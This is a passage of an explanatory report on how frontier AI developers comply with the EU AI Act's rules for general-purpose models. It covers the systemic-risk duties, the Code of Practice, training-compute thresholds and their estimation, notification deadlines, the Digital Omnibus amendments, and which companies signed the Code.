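# How frontier AI developers organize compliance with the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

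## What does EU law require of the makers of the most capable AI models?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and the rules get stricter as the intended use gets more dangerous. A shorter part, Chapter V, concerns the general-purpose models on which companies build many of those products. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that lawmakers added these rules only later in the negotiations, as a framework separate from the one for systems. A practical reason for the separation is that one large language model can end up in both a homework helper and a hacking tool, so its developer cannot name a single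 intended use.

Chapter V runs from Article 51 to Article 56. Articles 51 and 52 set out which models pose "systemic risk" and how their developers notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Article 53 lists the duties of every developer of a general-purpose model. Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which explain how a developer can meet all these duties.

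### Whom the rules cover

Four definitions decide whether a company has duties under Chapter V. The wording of all four is in the European Commission's *Article 3*.

A *general-purpose AI model* is a model that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems or applications. The definition applies however the model is released, whether anyone can download it or customers reach it through a paid service. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

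A *provider* is a company, person or public body that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even if the model is free. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the Act applies to providers wherever they are established, so a Californian developer that offers its model in the EU has the same duties as a French one. A company that only modifies or fine-tunes someone else's model does not automatically become a provider.

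*Placing on the market* is the first time anyone makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, paid or unpaid. This happens on a single date, and many of a developer's deadlines count back from it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, the rules apply even when a provider builds the model into an AI system, or uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect people's rights in the EU. The law may therefore apply to a developer that keeps its strongest model in-house.

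Under the Act, a *systemic risk* must meet three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it. Because the definition refers to the most advanced models, the level of capability it covers rises as the technology improves. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations.

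### The duties of every provider, and the added ones

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must do four things:

- write technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, keep it up to date, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
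- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting notices by which rightsholders refuse the use of their works for data mining;
- publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the Commission.

A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the parameters and the main facts about the model's architecture and use, unless the model poses systemic risk. Providers must also cooperate with the authorities, who must keep trade secrets confidential. The duties in Article 53 all concern information and copyright, and the article sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

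Article 55 places additional duties on providers of models with systemic risk, of which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) counts four. Providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks it may pose, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against attack and theft. A *serious incident* is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

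These duties take up only a few lines in the Act, and CSET found the law "relatively vague" on how to carry them out. The requirement to assess and mitigate systemic risks does not specify which tests to run, how much risk is too much, or who should decide.

### The AI Office and the Code

Developers deal with the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Act's references to the AI Office legally mean the Commission. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission alone supervises and enforces the duties of providers of general-purpose models, so a developer has one supervisor for its models rather than one in each of the 27 member states.

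The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds detail that the Act lacks. Independent experts drafted it over several rounds of comments from developers, civil society and other specialists, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Transparency and Copyright chapters cover the duties in Article 53, while the Safety and Security chapter covers those in Article 55 and is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the work on that chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have judged the Code adequate for showing compliance. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must comply with the Act by other means that the Commission finds adequate.

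The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments, each divided into more detailed "measures". Condensed from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they oblige a signatory to:

1. Adopt a Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how the company assesses, accepts and reduces systemic risk across its models.
2. Identify the systemic risks that the model could pose.
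3. Analyse each of those risks by testing the model, estimating the probability and severity of harm, and monitoring the model after release.
4. Set criteria for acceptable risk, and go ahead with the model only if the risks meet them.
5. Put safety measures in place, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and make them robust against people who try to get round them.
6. Protect the model and the infrastructure that holds it against theft and unauthorised access.
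7. Give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which applies the Framework to one model and justifies releasing it.
8. Assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, with enough staff, money and computing power to carry it.
9. Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.
10. Keep records of this work and, where managing systemic risk requires it, publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Reports.

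Under the second commitment, the list for every model includes four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

Commitments 2 to 6 deal directly with the model and its dangers. The other five cover governance (documents, responsibilities and reports), where the Code goes well beyond the wording of Article 55. The Act does require incident reports, but the Framework and the Model Report come from the Code, so a provider that has not signed it could in principle satisfy Article 55 without producing either under that name.

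### The dates, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including by fines, begin |
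| 2 August 2027 | Providers must have brought models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance |

For a year, developers had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. The last date in the table applies only to older models. In July 2025 CSET named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models in the systemic-risk category. All four were on sale before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply. Models that first reached the EU market after 2 August 2025 have no grace period. Because developers replace their leading models quickly, the later deadline matters less with each release.

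The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026, a few days before enforcement began. It drew attention mainly because it postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. Technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise those systems were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore moved the rules' start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

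The amendments do not extend this delay to general-purpose models. They leave Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, along with the August 2027 deadline for older models. The law firm Steptoe likewise advises in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) that the amendments neither suspend nor defer the obligations for general-purpose models.

Some changes do affect the developers of such models, in minor ways. The original Article 56 allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a legal act that would have given the code general validity across the EU. The amended version removes that option, and the Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The reason given in the preamble is that codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so a regulator doesn't have to presume that a company following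 the Code complies with the Act. CSET had described such a presumption as a strong incentive to sign, but that was a misreading even in 2025, because Article 53 attaches the presumption to European harmonised standards, which are a different instrument.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems that a company builds on its own model or on that of another company in the same group, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts. If a developer sells a chatbot based on its own model, the AI Office will therefore usually supervise both the model and the chatbot. The amendments require the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources for enforcement, though only within the normal budget procedure.

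### Two different questions about the same release

Companies in regulated industries commonly split the work such rules create between two groups of staff. The *compliance function* identifies the company's legal duties, makes sure the company meets them, and keeps evidence that it does. The *risk management function* judges how dangerous the product is and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

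A signatory of the Code must give the AI Office access to a Model Report by the time it releases the model (Measure 7.7). If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, an interim report will do, and the full one may follow up to 15 business days later. The company may release the model only if it has also determined that the risks are acceptable (Measure 4.2). It can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, a compliance officer might confirm that the report contains every required part, that it reached the AI Office and that the company has kept a copy, while a risk manager reads test results showing that the model can help an amateur break into corporate networks and that a simple trick defeats the filter meant to prevent this. The model would then not be safe enough to release, even though the report had been filed.

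Conversely, a company can break the commitment without endangering anyone, for example by releasing a harmless model and sending the report a month late.

Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to include a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. A compliance officer can confirm that the justification is there, but only someone who understands the tests can judge whether it is correct. One of the Code's recitals calls on signatories to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, apparently to prevent box-ticking. Much of the Code's wording also requires judgement. For example, safeguards must be "appropriate" and methods "state of the art", and nobody can confirm either from a checklist.

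Still, the Code lets each company set the decisive standard, its criteria for acceptable risk. Signatories may later change these criteria by updating their Frameworks, provided that they record how and why they did so and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. A company that relaxed its criteria shortly before a launch would have to justify the change to the AI Office, but the Code does not require it to wait for the office's consent. CSET therefore overstated the constraint when it argued that a company cannot loosen its criteria when a release is due because it has to define them beforehand.

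## How does a developer know that a model is covered, and what must it tell the Commission?

The added duties in Article 55 apply only to models with systemic risk, so a developer first has to find out whether it has one. In most cases, this depends on the amount of computation used in training. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

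The Act gives little detail on how to do the counting. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide most of what is missing. They do not bind developers, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

The guidelines also set a lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission looks for more than 10^23 FLOP and an ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. Its consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. This lower test is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and its developer can reach that conclusion on its own.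 Above 10^25 FLOP, by contrast, a developer must notify the Commission and then persuade it that the presumption is wrong.

The European Commission's *Article 52* also lets the Commission designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as presenting systemic risk. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office. The criteria, set out in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The provider's added duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, but it needs new reasons.

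If a company doesn't notify the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the company. The duties apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

### What goes into the count

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples of what to include and what to leave out.

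| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, the long first run on a large body of data | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's parameters | Exploratory research, and failed experiments whose results the company discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the company throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
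| Training other models whose weights the company merges into this one | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs this one learns to imitate (distillation) |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers |

If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. It does not count compute used for research that only taught its staff how to train more efficiently, however large the amount.

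Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones, does not appear on either list by name. But the model generates these attempts as data for its own training, so the general rule seems to cover all of them, including the failures. Developers now use a good deal of compute at this stage, so a developer that counted only pre-training could greatly underestimate its training compute.

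### Estimating from the design, or from the chips

The first accepted method works from the model's architecture. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter on the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction (one multiplication and one addition). It takes about four more on the backward pass, when the training algorithm works out how to adjust each parameter. Hence the approximation

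C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold. Every trillion tokens adds 2.4 × 10^24, so the run crosses 10^25 at about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through.

The Commission gives this formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, so it defines P as the total number of parameters. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. For those, P should be the number of active parameters. If the 400 billion parameters in the example were the active part of a model with 2 trillion, using the total would give 1.8 × 10^26, five times the correct figure. The guidelines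 also give a more general formula, the number of passes times the number of operations in each pass, which works for both kinds of model.

The formula also errs on long documents, because it leaves out the work of relating each token to the others, which grows with the length of the text. Under the guidelines, this work is negligible if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, which is true of every large model by an enormous margin. This looks like a mistake, because the relevant figure is not the number of parameters but the width of the network's layers, usually thousands or tens of thousands of units. A company that trains on texts of several hundred thousand tokens would do better to count the operations directly.

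The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U the share of that peak the chips achieve. Suppose a company runs 16,000 chips at 40% utilization, and each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, close to the figure the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100. Together the chips perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^25 operations after 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days. The full run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations would take 65 days.

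If the number of chips changes during training, the company applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. All operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so switching to faster, lower-precision arithmetic shortens training but doesn't reduce the total. Utilization is usually the least certain input. Using 35% instead of 40% lowers the total by an eighth.

Providers may use either method, or another one, as long as they document their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. They must also judge the result accurate to within 30% of the estimate they report. If the estimate is 8 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and the threshold of 10^25, the true figure could be above the threshold. The guidelines have no special rule for estimates in this range, and a careful company would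 either refine its estimate or notify the Commission.

### A notice that can fall due before the threshold does

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". Providers usually know this well before the model meets the threshold, because they have to plan a large training run and set aside chips for it. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the two-week period begins. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life, because later training could push the model over the threshold.

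If the company in the 16,000-chip example settles its plan on the day training begins, its notice is due by day 14. The model doesn't cross 10^25 FLOP until day 18, so a company that waited until then to notify the Commission would miss the deadline.

The notice can be short. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures (here 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP) and explains how the company arrived at the number, including any approximations. It need not describe what the model can do, and the model may not exist yet. The notice matters in practice because some of the Code's deadlines for documents run from it.

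A provider that thinks the presumption is wrong in its case can attach arguments to the notice, but it bears the burden of proof. It would usually argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission asks for benchmark results to support this, or forecasts if the model is unfinished. It also strongly advises including any other information relevant to capability, such as the architecture, the amount of data and the tools the model will use. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 has a better chance than one at 10^26.

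The Commission will not exempt a model because its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests or plans to filter its outputs. These safeguards reduce a systemic risk that the model still poses, and they are part of the risk management that Article 55 requires.

A provider that sends arguments also stays bound by the duties until the Commission informs it that the arguments have been accepted. If the Commission intends to reject them, it first sends the provider a draft decision, and the provider can respond. Acceptance depends on the facts behind it, so the provider must notify the Commission again if those facts change substantially, for instance if further training makes the model much more capable.

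### What this requires inside the company

The guidelines prescribe no internal procedure except documenting the estimate. But a company probably could not meet the two-week limit without a compute ledger, a running record of all the jobs that count towards each model's total. For every job, the ledger would need to include the type and number of chips, the hours, the measured utilization and the purpose.

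The purpose of each computing job is hard to track. An evaluation, an abandoned experiment and a synthetic-data job may run on the same cluster in the same week, and only the synthetic-data job counts. Engineers would have to label jobs when they start them, since working out the purpose later from usage logs involves a lot of guessing. Some labels will also change, because the compute used in an experiment in generating data counts only if the data ends up in the training set.

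Generating synthetic data can add more to a model's compute total than training on it, even when the developer discards most of the text. Suppose a company uses a 400-billion-parameter model to generate 1 trillion tokens and keeps a tenth of them. Generation needs only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter per token, which comes to 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model of the same size on the 100 billion tokens it kept takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

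The duty to notify depends on how much compute the company expects to use, and a ledger only records past use. Someone therefore has to add up the compute planned for pre-training, post-training and data generation before the run starts, and again whenever the plan changes. The result is rarely in doubt for a flagship model, so the forecast matters more for mid-sized models and for a company approaching 10^25 FLOP for the first time.

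The staff who allocate chips are the first to learn that a model will cross the threshold, but they seldom deal with regulators. Lawyers who first hear about the model during launch preparations may be months late. A developer can avoid this by naming someone in compliance to receive every compute forecast above a set level, such as 7.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations, and giving that person the authority to notify the Commission. That person should also record the date the company learned that the model would cross the threshold, because the two-week notification deadline runs from that date.

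Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to confirm which of their models are currently subject to the rules and to document the basis for their conclusions. This documentation is most useful for models that a company has decided are not covered. If the AI Office asks why it never received a notice for a model at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the company will need the documentation to explain its decision.

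All this is record-keeping and doesn't require anyone to judge the model's dangers. But the risk management function can use the forecast to learn early that a large model is coming and that testing it will take people and time.

### When an update is a new model

Developers revise their models constantly, so they need to know when a revision starts the process again. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and treats everything the same provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model. Further fine-tuning adds to the compute total and requires the provider to update its documents, but it does not create a new model.

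A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model in the example, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or some 22 days on the same 16,000 chips. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. If the original has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission. Its documentation under Article 53 need cover only the modification.

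The Commission concedes that few modifications reach this level today. The tests are also stricter for outsiders, who create a new model if they add a third to the original's compute, while the original developer can double it without creating one. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot foresee how such a large change by someone else would affect the risks. The developer's own changes fall under the risk assessment it must continue throughout the model's lifecycle.

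The definition of a new model also determines whether a provider can use the grace period for older models. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began to apply. By mid-September, *The EU AI Act Newsletter* (Uuk, 2025) was covering concerns about whether the company had complied. In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller complained that OpenAI had not published a meaningful summary of the training content, which Article 53 requires of every provider. The system card, the technical report released with the model, covered the training data in one sentence, which listed public internet data, partners' data and material from users, trainers and researchers.

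The summary was due at release if GPT-5 was a new model, but could wait until 2027 if it was a later stage of a model that OpenAI already had on the market. Under the guidelines, whether it counts as new depends on whether it began with its own large pre-training run, which outsiders could not check.

But the uncertainty probably explains little of the delay. Open Future found the same gap in Google's Gemini 3 and in the 3-series of the French developer Mistral. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summaries, although small open-source teams had produced good ones. They suspected that the companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. The timing of OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 fits that suspicion. The model has been on the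 EU market since 23 April 2026, but the summary is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) states that GPT-5.5 is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model" and that the summary also covers later releases in the model's lifecycle. OpenAI published a separate summary for an earlier version, *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, which reports less video and an earlier cut-off date for the data. Version numbers therefore don't reliably show which releases the law treats as one model.

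Outsiders cannot check a model's training compute from the summaries. For text, OpenAI ticked the highest range on the Commission's template, more than 10 trillion tokens, but its summary doesn't give the number of parameters. A dense model trained on 10 trillion tokens would exceed 10^25 FLOP if it had more than about 167 billion parameters.

The same question came up with the next version. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* notes that GPT-5.6 Luna had a summary while GPT-5.6 Sol did not. It accepts that one summary could cover both if Luna was the base for Sol, unless the two differed significantly, and it treats them as separate models. This is stricter than the Commission's position, which applies the test of significant change only to modifications by other companies. On the Commission's position, one summary is enough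 if OpenAI built both models from one pre-training run, however much they differ, but Sol needs its own summary if each model had a separate run.

### Whether compute is a good measure of risk

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Two examples in the annex to its guidelines illustrate this, probably unintentionally. Training a model with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which puts it above the lower threshold for general-purpose models. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which puts it below the threshold, although it is probably the more capable of the two.

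Better training methods also let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a threshold that covered the dangerous models of 2024 may miss equally dangerous ones later. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model, makes the problem worse. A model with 30 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the threshold, even if its parent took 10^26. The compute used to generate the parent's outputs may count toward the smaller model's total, but the compute used to train the parent does not. The guidelines do not settle whether the smaller model is part of the parent's lifecycle when one company makes both, but the Commission might treat it that way, since it lists distillation among the techniques that make it harder to distinguish one model from another.

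The number of operations used to train a model also doesn't reflect much of what makes it dangerous in use. According to Mondaq's *New Era of Compliance in the EU for Large General-Purpose AI Models*, the Act links systemic risk to a model's reach, its autonomy, its access to tools, how its developer releases it and whether users can remove its safeguards.

The threshold can also capture models that are less capable than the most advanced ones. When the European Commission first explained the threshold, the research group Epoch AI estimated that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros, which kept the number of affected companies small. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross 10^25 with models well behind the leaders, and the presumption that such models match the most advanced ones will be wrong more often. The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks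 through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and it says it is obliged to adjust the threshold when technology requires it.

The main argument for using compute is that a company can calculate it before the model exists. Capability tests can't be run that early, so a rule based only on test results could not give the AI Office notice before training. Compute also combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one figure, which developers can estimate from records they mostly keep already. The threshold only selects the models that need closer examination, and the evaluations that follow assess how dangerous those models are.

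That defence works well for models above the threshold, where a mistake means some extra work for the developer until the Commission accepts its arguments, but less well for models below it. The law treats a model that matches the most advanced ones as having systemic risk, whatever its compute, and its provider must meet the added duties as soon as the model reaches that level. But under the current guidelines only the compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify, so the Commission has to find such a model itself or learn of it from the scientific panel.

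## What changes when a developer signs the Code, signs part of it or refuses?

A company whose model falls under the rules has to decide how to show the Commission that it complies. It can sign the whole Code, sign only some chapters, or sign nothing and prove compliance in its own way. Its duties under the AI Act are the same in all three cases, but the choice affects what it must prove and how much questioning it can expect.

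A developer signs the Code by emailing a signed form to the AI Office. According to the European Commission, the form must be signed by someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. There is no deadline for signing, and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

### Who signed, and the reasons they gave

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission announced about 26 signatories, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. An older version of the European Commission's list has 28 names. By September 2026 the list was down to 21:

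- six large developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI;
- fifteen others: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

The Commission lists Elon Musk's xAI separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and all Chinese developers are absent from the list. Eight lesser-known firms, including Lawise and Accexible, were on the older version but have since been removed, and the Commission gives no reason. Some of them may have decided they had no need to sign, because a firm that only builds products on other developers' models has no provider duties.

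The number of signatories is not a reliable measure of how many companies apply the safety chapter, because the chapter is optional for providers with no systemic-risk model in development or planned. Those that sign it anyway are expected to name the models it will cover.

Anthropic explained its decision by saying that the Code advances transparency, safety and accountability. It also said that the Frameworks the Code requires build on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published almost two years earlier. It asked for flexibility because it had revised that policy several times and the industry was still working out how to assess some of the risks.

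OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* made the company's signature conditional on the AI Board approving the text as it stood. OpenAI presented the Code as reinforcing its existing practices, such as its Preparedness Framework and the system cards it publishes with major models. Most of the announcement was about business in Europe, including data centres, ChatGPT in schools and national start-up funds. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that a year later, days before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work lines up with the Code.

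Both companies already had roughly the kind of safety policy the Code calls for, so signing took less work for them than it would for a developer starting from nothing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was less specific, telling Reuters that Microsoft would probably sign but that he had not yet read the documents. In the same remarks, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry.

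Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025. Kroet (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, who objected that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that go far beyond the scope of the Act. Kaplan has a point about scope, since the Framework and the Model Report come only from the Code. His complaint about uncertainty is a weaker reason to refuse, because the Act does not describe what a company outside the Code must do instead.

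xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. The company declared its support for AI safety and, according to TechInformed, accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". xAI thus took on the chapter with by far the most work in it and turned down the two that apply to every provider.

It is harder to explain why the Chinese developers haven't signed. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, discusses their absence from a different code, on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations have signed. (Meta is one of them, so it doesn't object to all such codes.) The commentary suggests that if Chinese developers sign and promote their downloadable models in Europe, the Chinese government may restrict the export of the strongest ones, but if they stay out, European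 regulators will examine them case by case. This is the commentator's conjecture, not any developer's statement, but it would apply equally to the general-purpose Code.

The same commentary equates the 10^25 threshold with a size of about 70 billion parameters, which is misleading. By the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens, a model of that size crosses the threshold only after training on about 24 trillion tokens. Some well-known Chinese models may therefore fall below the threshold, and their developers would not need the safety chapter unless the Commission designated the model. They would still have duties under Article 53.

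### What the law gives a signatory

The legal effect comes from two nearly identical paragraphs, Article 53(4) for the duties of every provider and Article 55(2) for the added ones. They describe three ways to show compliance:

1. A provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, until a harmonised standard is published.
2. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, gets a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty in question.
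3. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

Suppose the Commission suspects that a developer did too little to test whether its model could carry out cyberattacks. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard for such tests, the Commission would have to rebut the presumption that they were sufficient. If the developer followed the Code, the Commission can hardly object to the method in general, because it has already judged the Code adequate. But it can still find that the tests, as the developer ran them, fall short of Article 55. A developer that followed neither must first persuade the Commission that its method is adequate, and then that it applied the method well.

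This is consistent with the Code's stated objectives, under which adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Article 56 doesn't add a presumption of compliance either, so signing does not provide the protection that CSET's reading implies.

The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, but the Act contains no separate penalty for missing a deadline that exists only in the Code. A signatory that departs from the Code will often infringe the Act too, because it loses the evidence of compliance it was relying on. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine, which probably helps a signatory that kept most of them.

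Signing does not guarantee compliance either. Blankvoort and colleagues found three developers without training-content summaries in March 2026. Two of them, OpenAI and Google, had signed the whole Code, and the third, xAI, had signed one chapter.

### The three choices, worked through

| | Whole Code | Safety and Security chapter only (xAI) | No signature (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for Article 53 | Adherence to the Transparency and Copyright chapters | Alternative adequate means | Alternative adequate means |
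| Proof for Article 55 | Adherence to the Safety and Security chapter | Adherence to the Safety and Security chapter | Alternative adequate means |
| Main documents | The Code's documentation form, a copyright policy, a Framework and Model Reports | A Framework and Model Reports, plus its own documentation and copyright policy with an explanation of how they satisfy the Act | Its own documents throughout, with an explanation of how they satisfy the Act |
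| Scrutiny to expect | Checks on whether it keeps to the Code | Checks on the safety chapter, fuller questions on the rest | More requests for information and for access to the model |

#### Signing everything

For a full signatory, most of the legal work is collecting evidence. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts 40 measures in the final Code, and a company's lawyers can note for each one which document shows compliance and who keeps it. The Transparency chapter includes a form for the technical documentation. In return for signing, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, so its questions are easier to predict.

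Two provisions seem to give signatories some flexibility. One is a recital in the safety chapter (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*) on companies that achieve equal or better safety by other, more efficient means. Under the recital, such innovations should count as advancing the state of the art and merit "consideration for wider adoption". This does not clearly permit a signatory to skip a measure, so one with a better method would be wise to raise it with the AI Office before dropping the method in the Code.

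Signing also brings a developer under the European Commission's good-faith policy. In 2025 the Commission accepted that companies might need time to implement everything in the Code, such as the cybersecurity measures. It said it would not necessarily treat a signatory that was late in implementing them as having broken its commitments, and would help it catch up instead. Its reason was that the Code had only just come out, which offers little justification for a company with the same gaps at the end of 2026.

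#### Signing one chapter

xAI can use the Code for its safety duties, but the European Commission states that it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other adequate means. The practical difference is smaller than the word "overreach" suggests. One of the Code's five copyright measures, for example, commits signatories to identify and respect rightsholders' reservations when they crawl the web. xAI has made no such commitment, yet Article 53 requires every provider to have a policy for doing just that.

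xAI gains a choice of methods. It can design its own way of detecting reservations and its own format for the documentation, and it avoids any copyright measure that goes beyond the Act, such as the one on reducing the risk that a model's outputs infringe copyright. The price is that xAI has to explain why its methods are adequate, while a full signatory can cite the chapter.

#### Signing nothing

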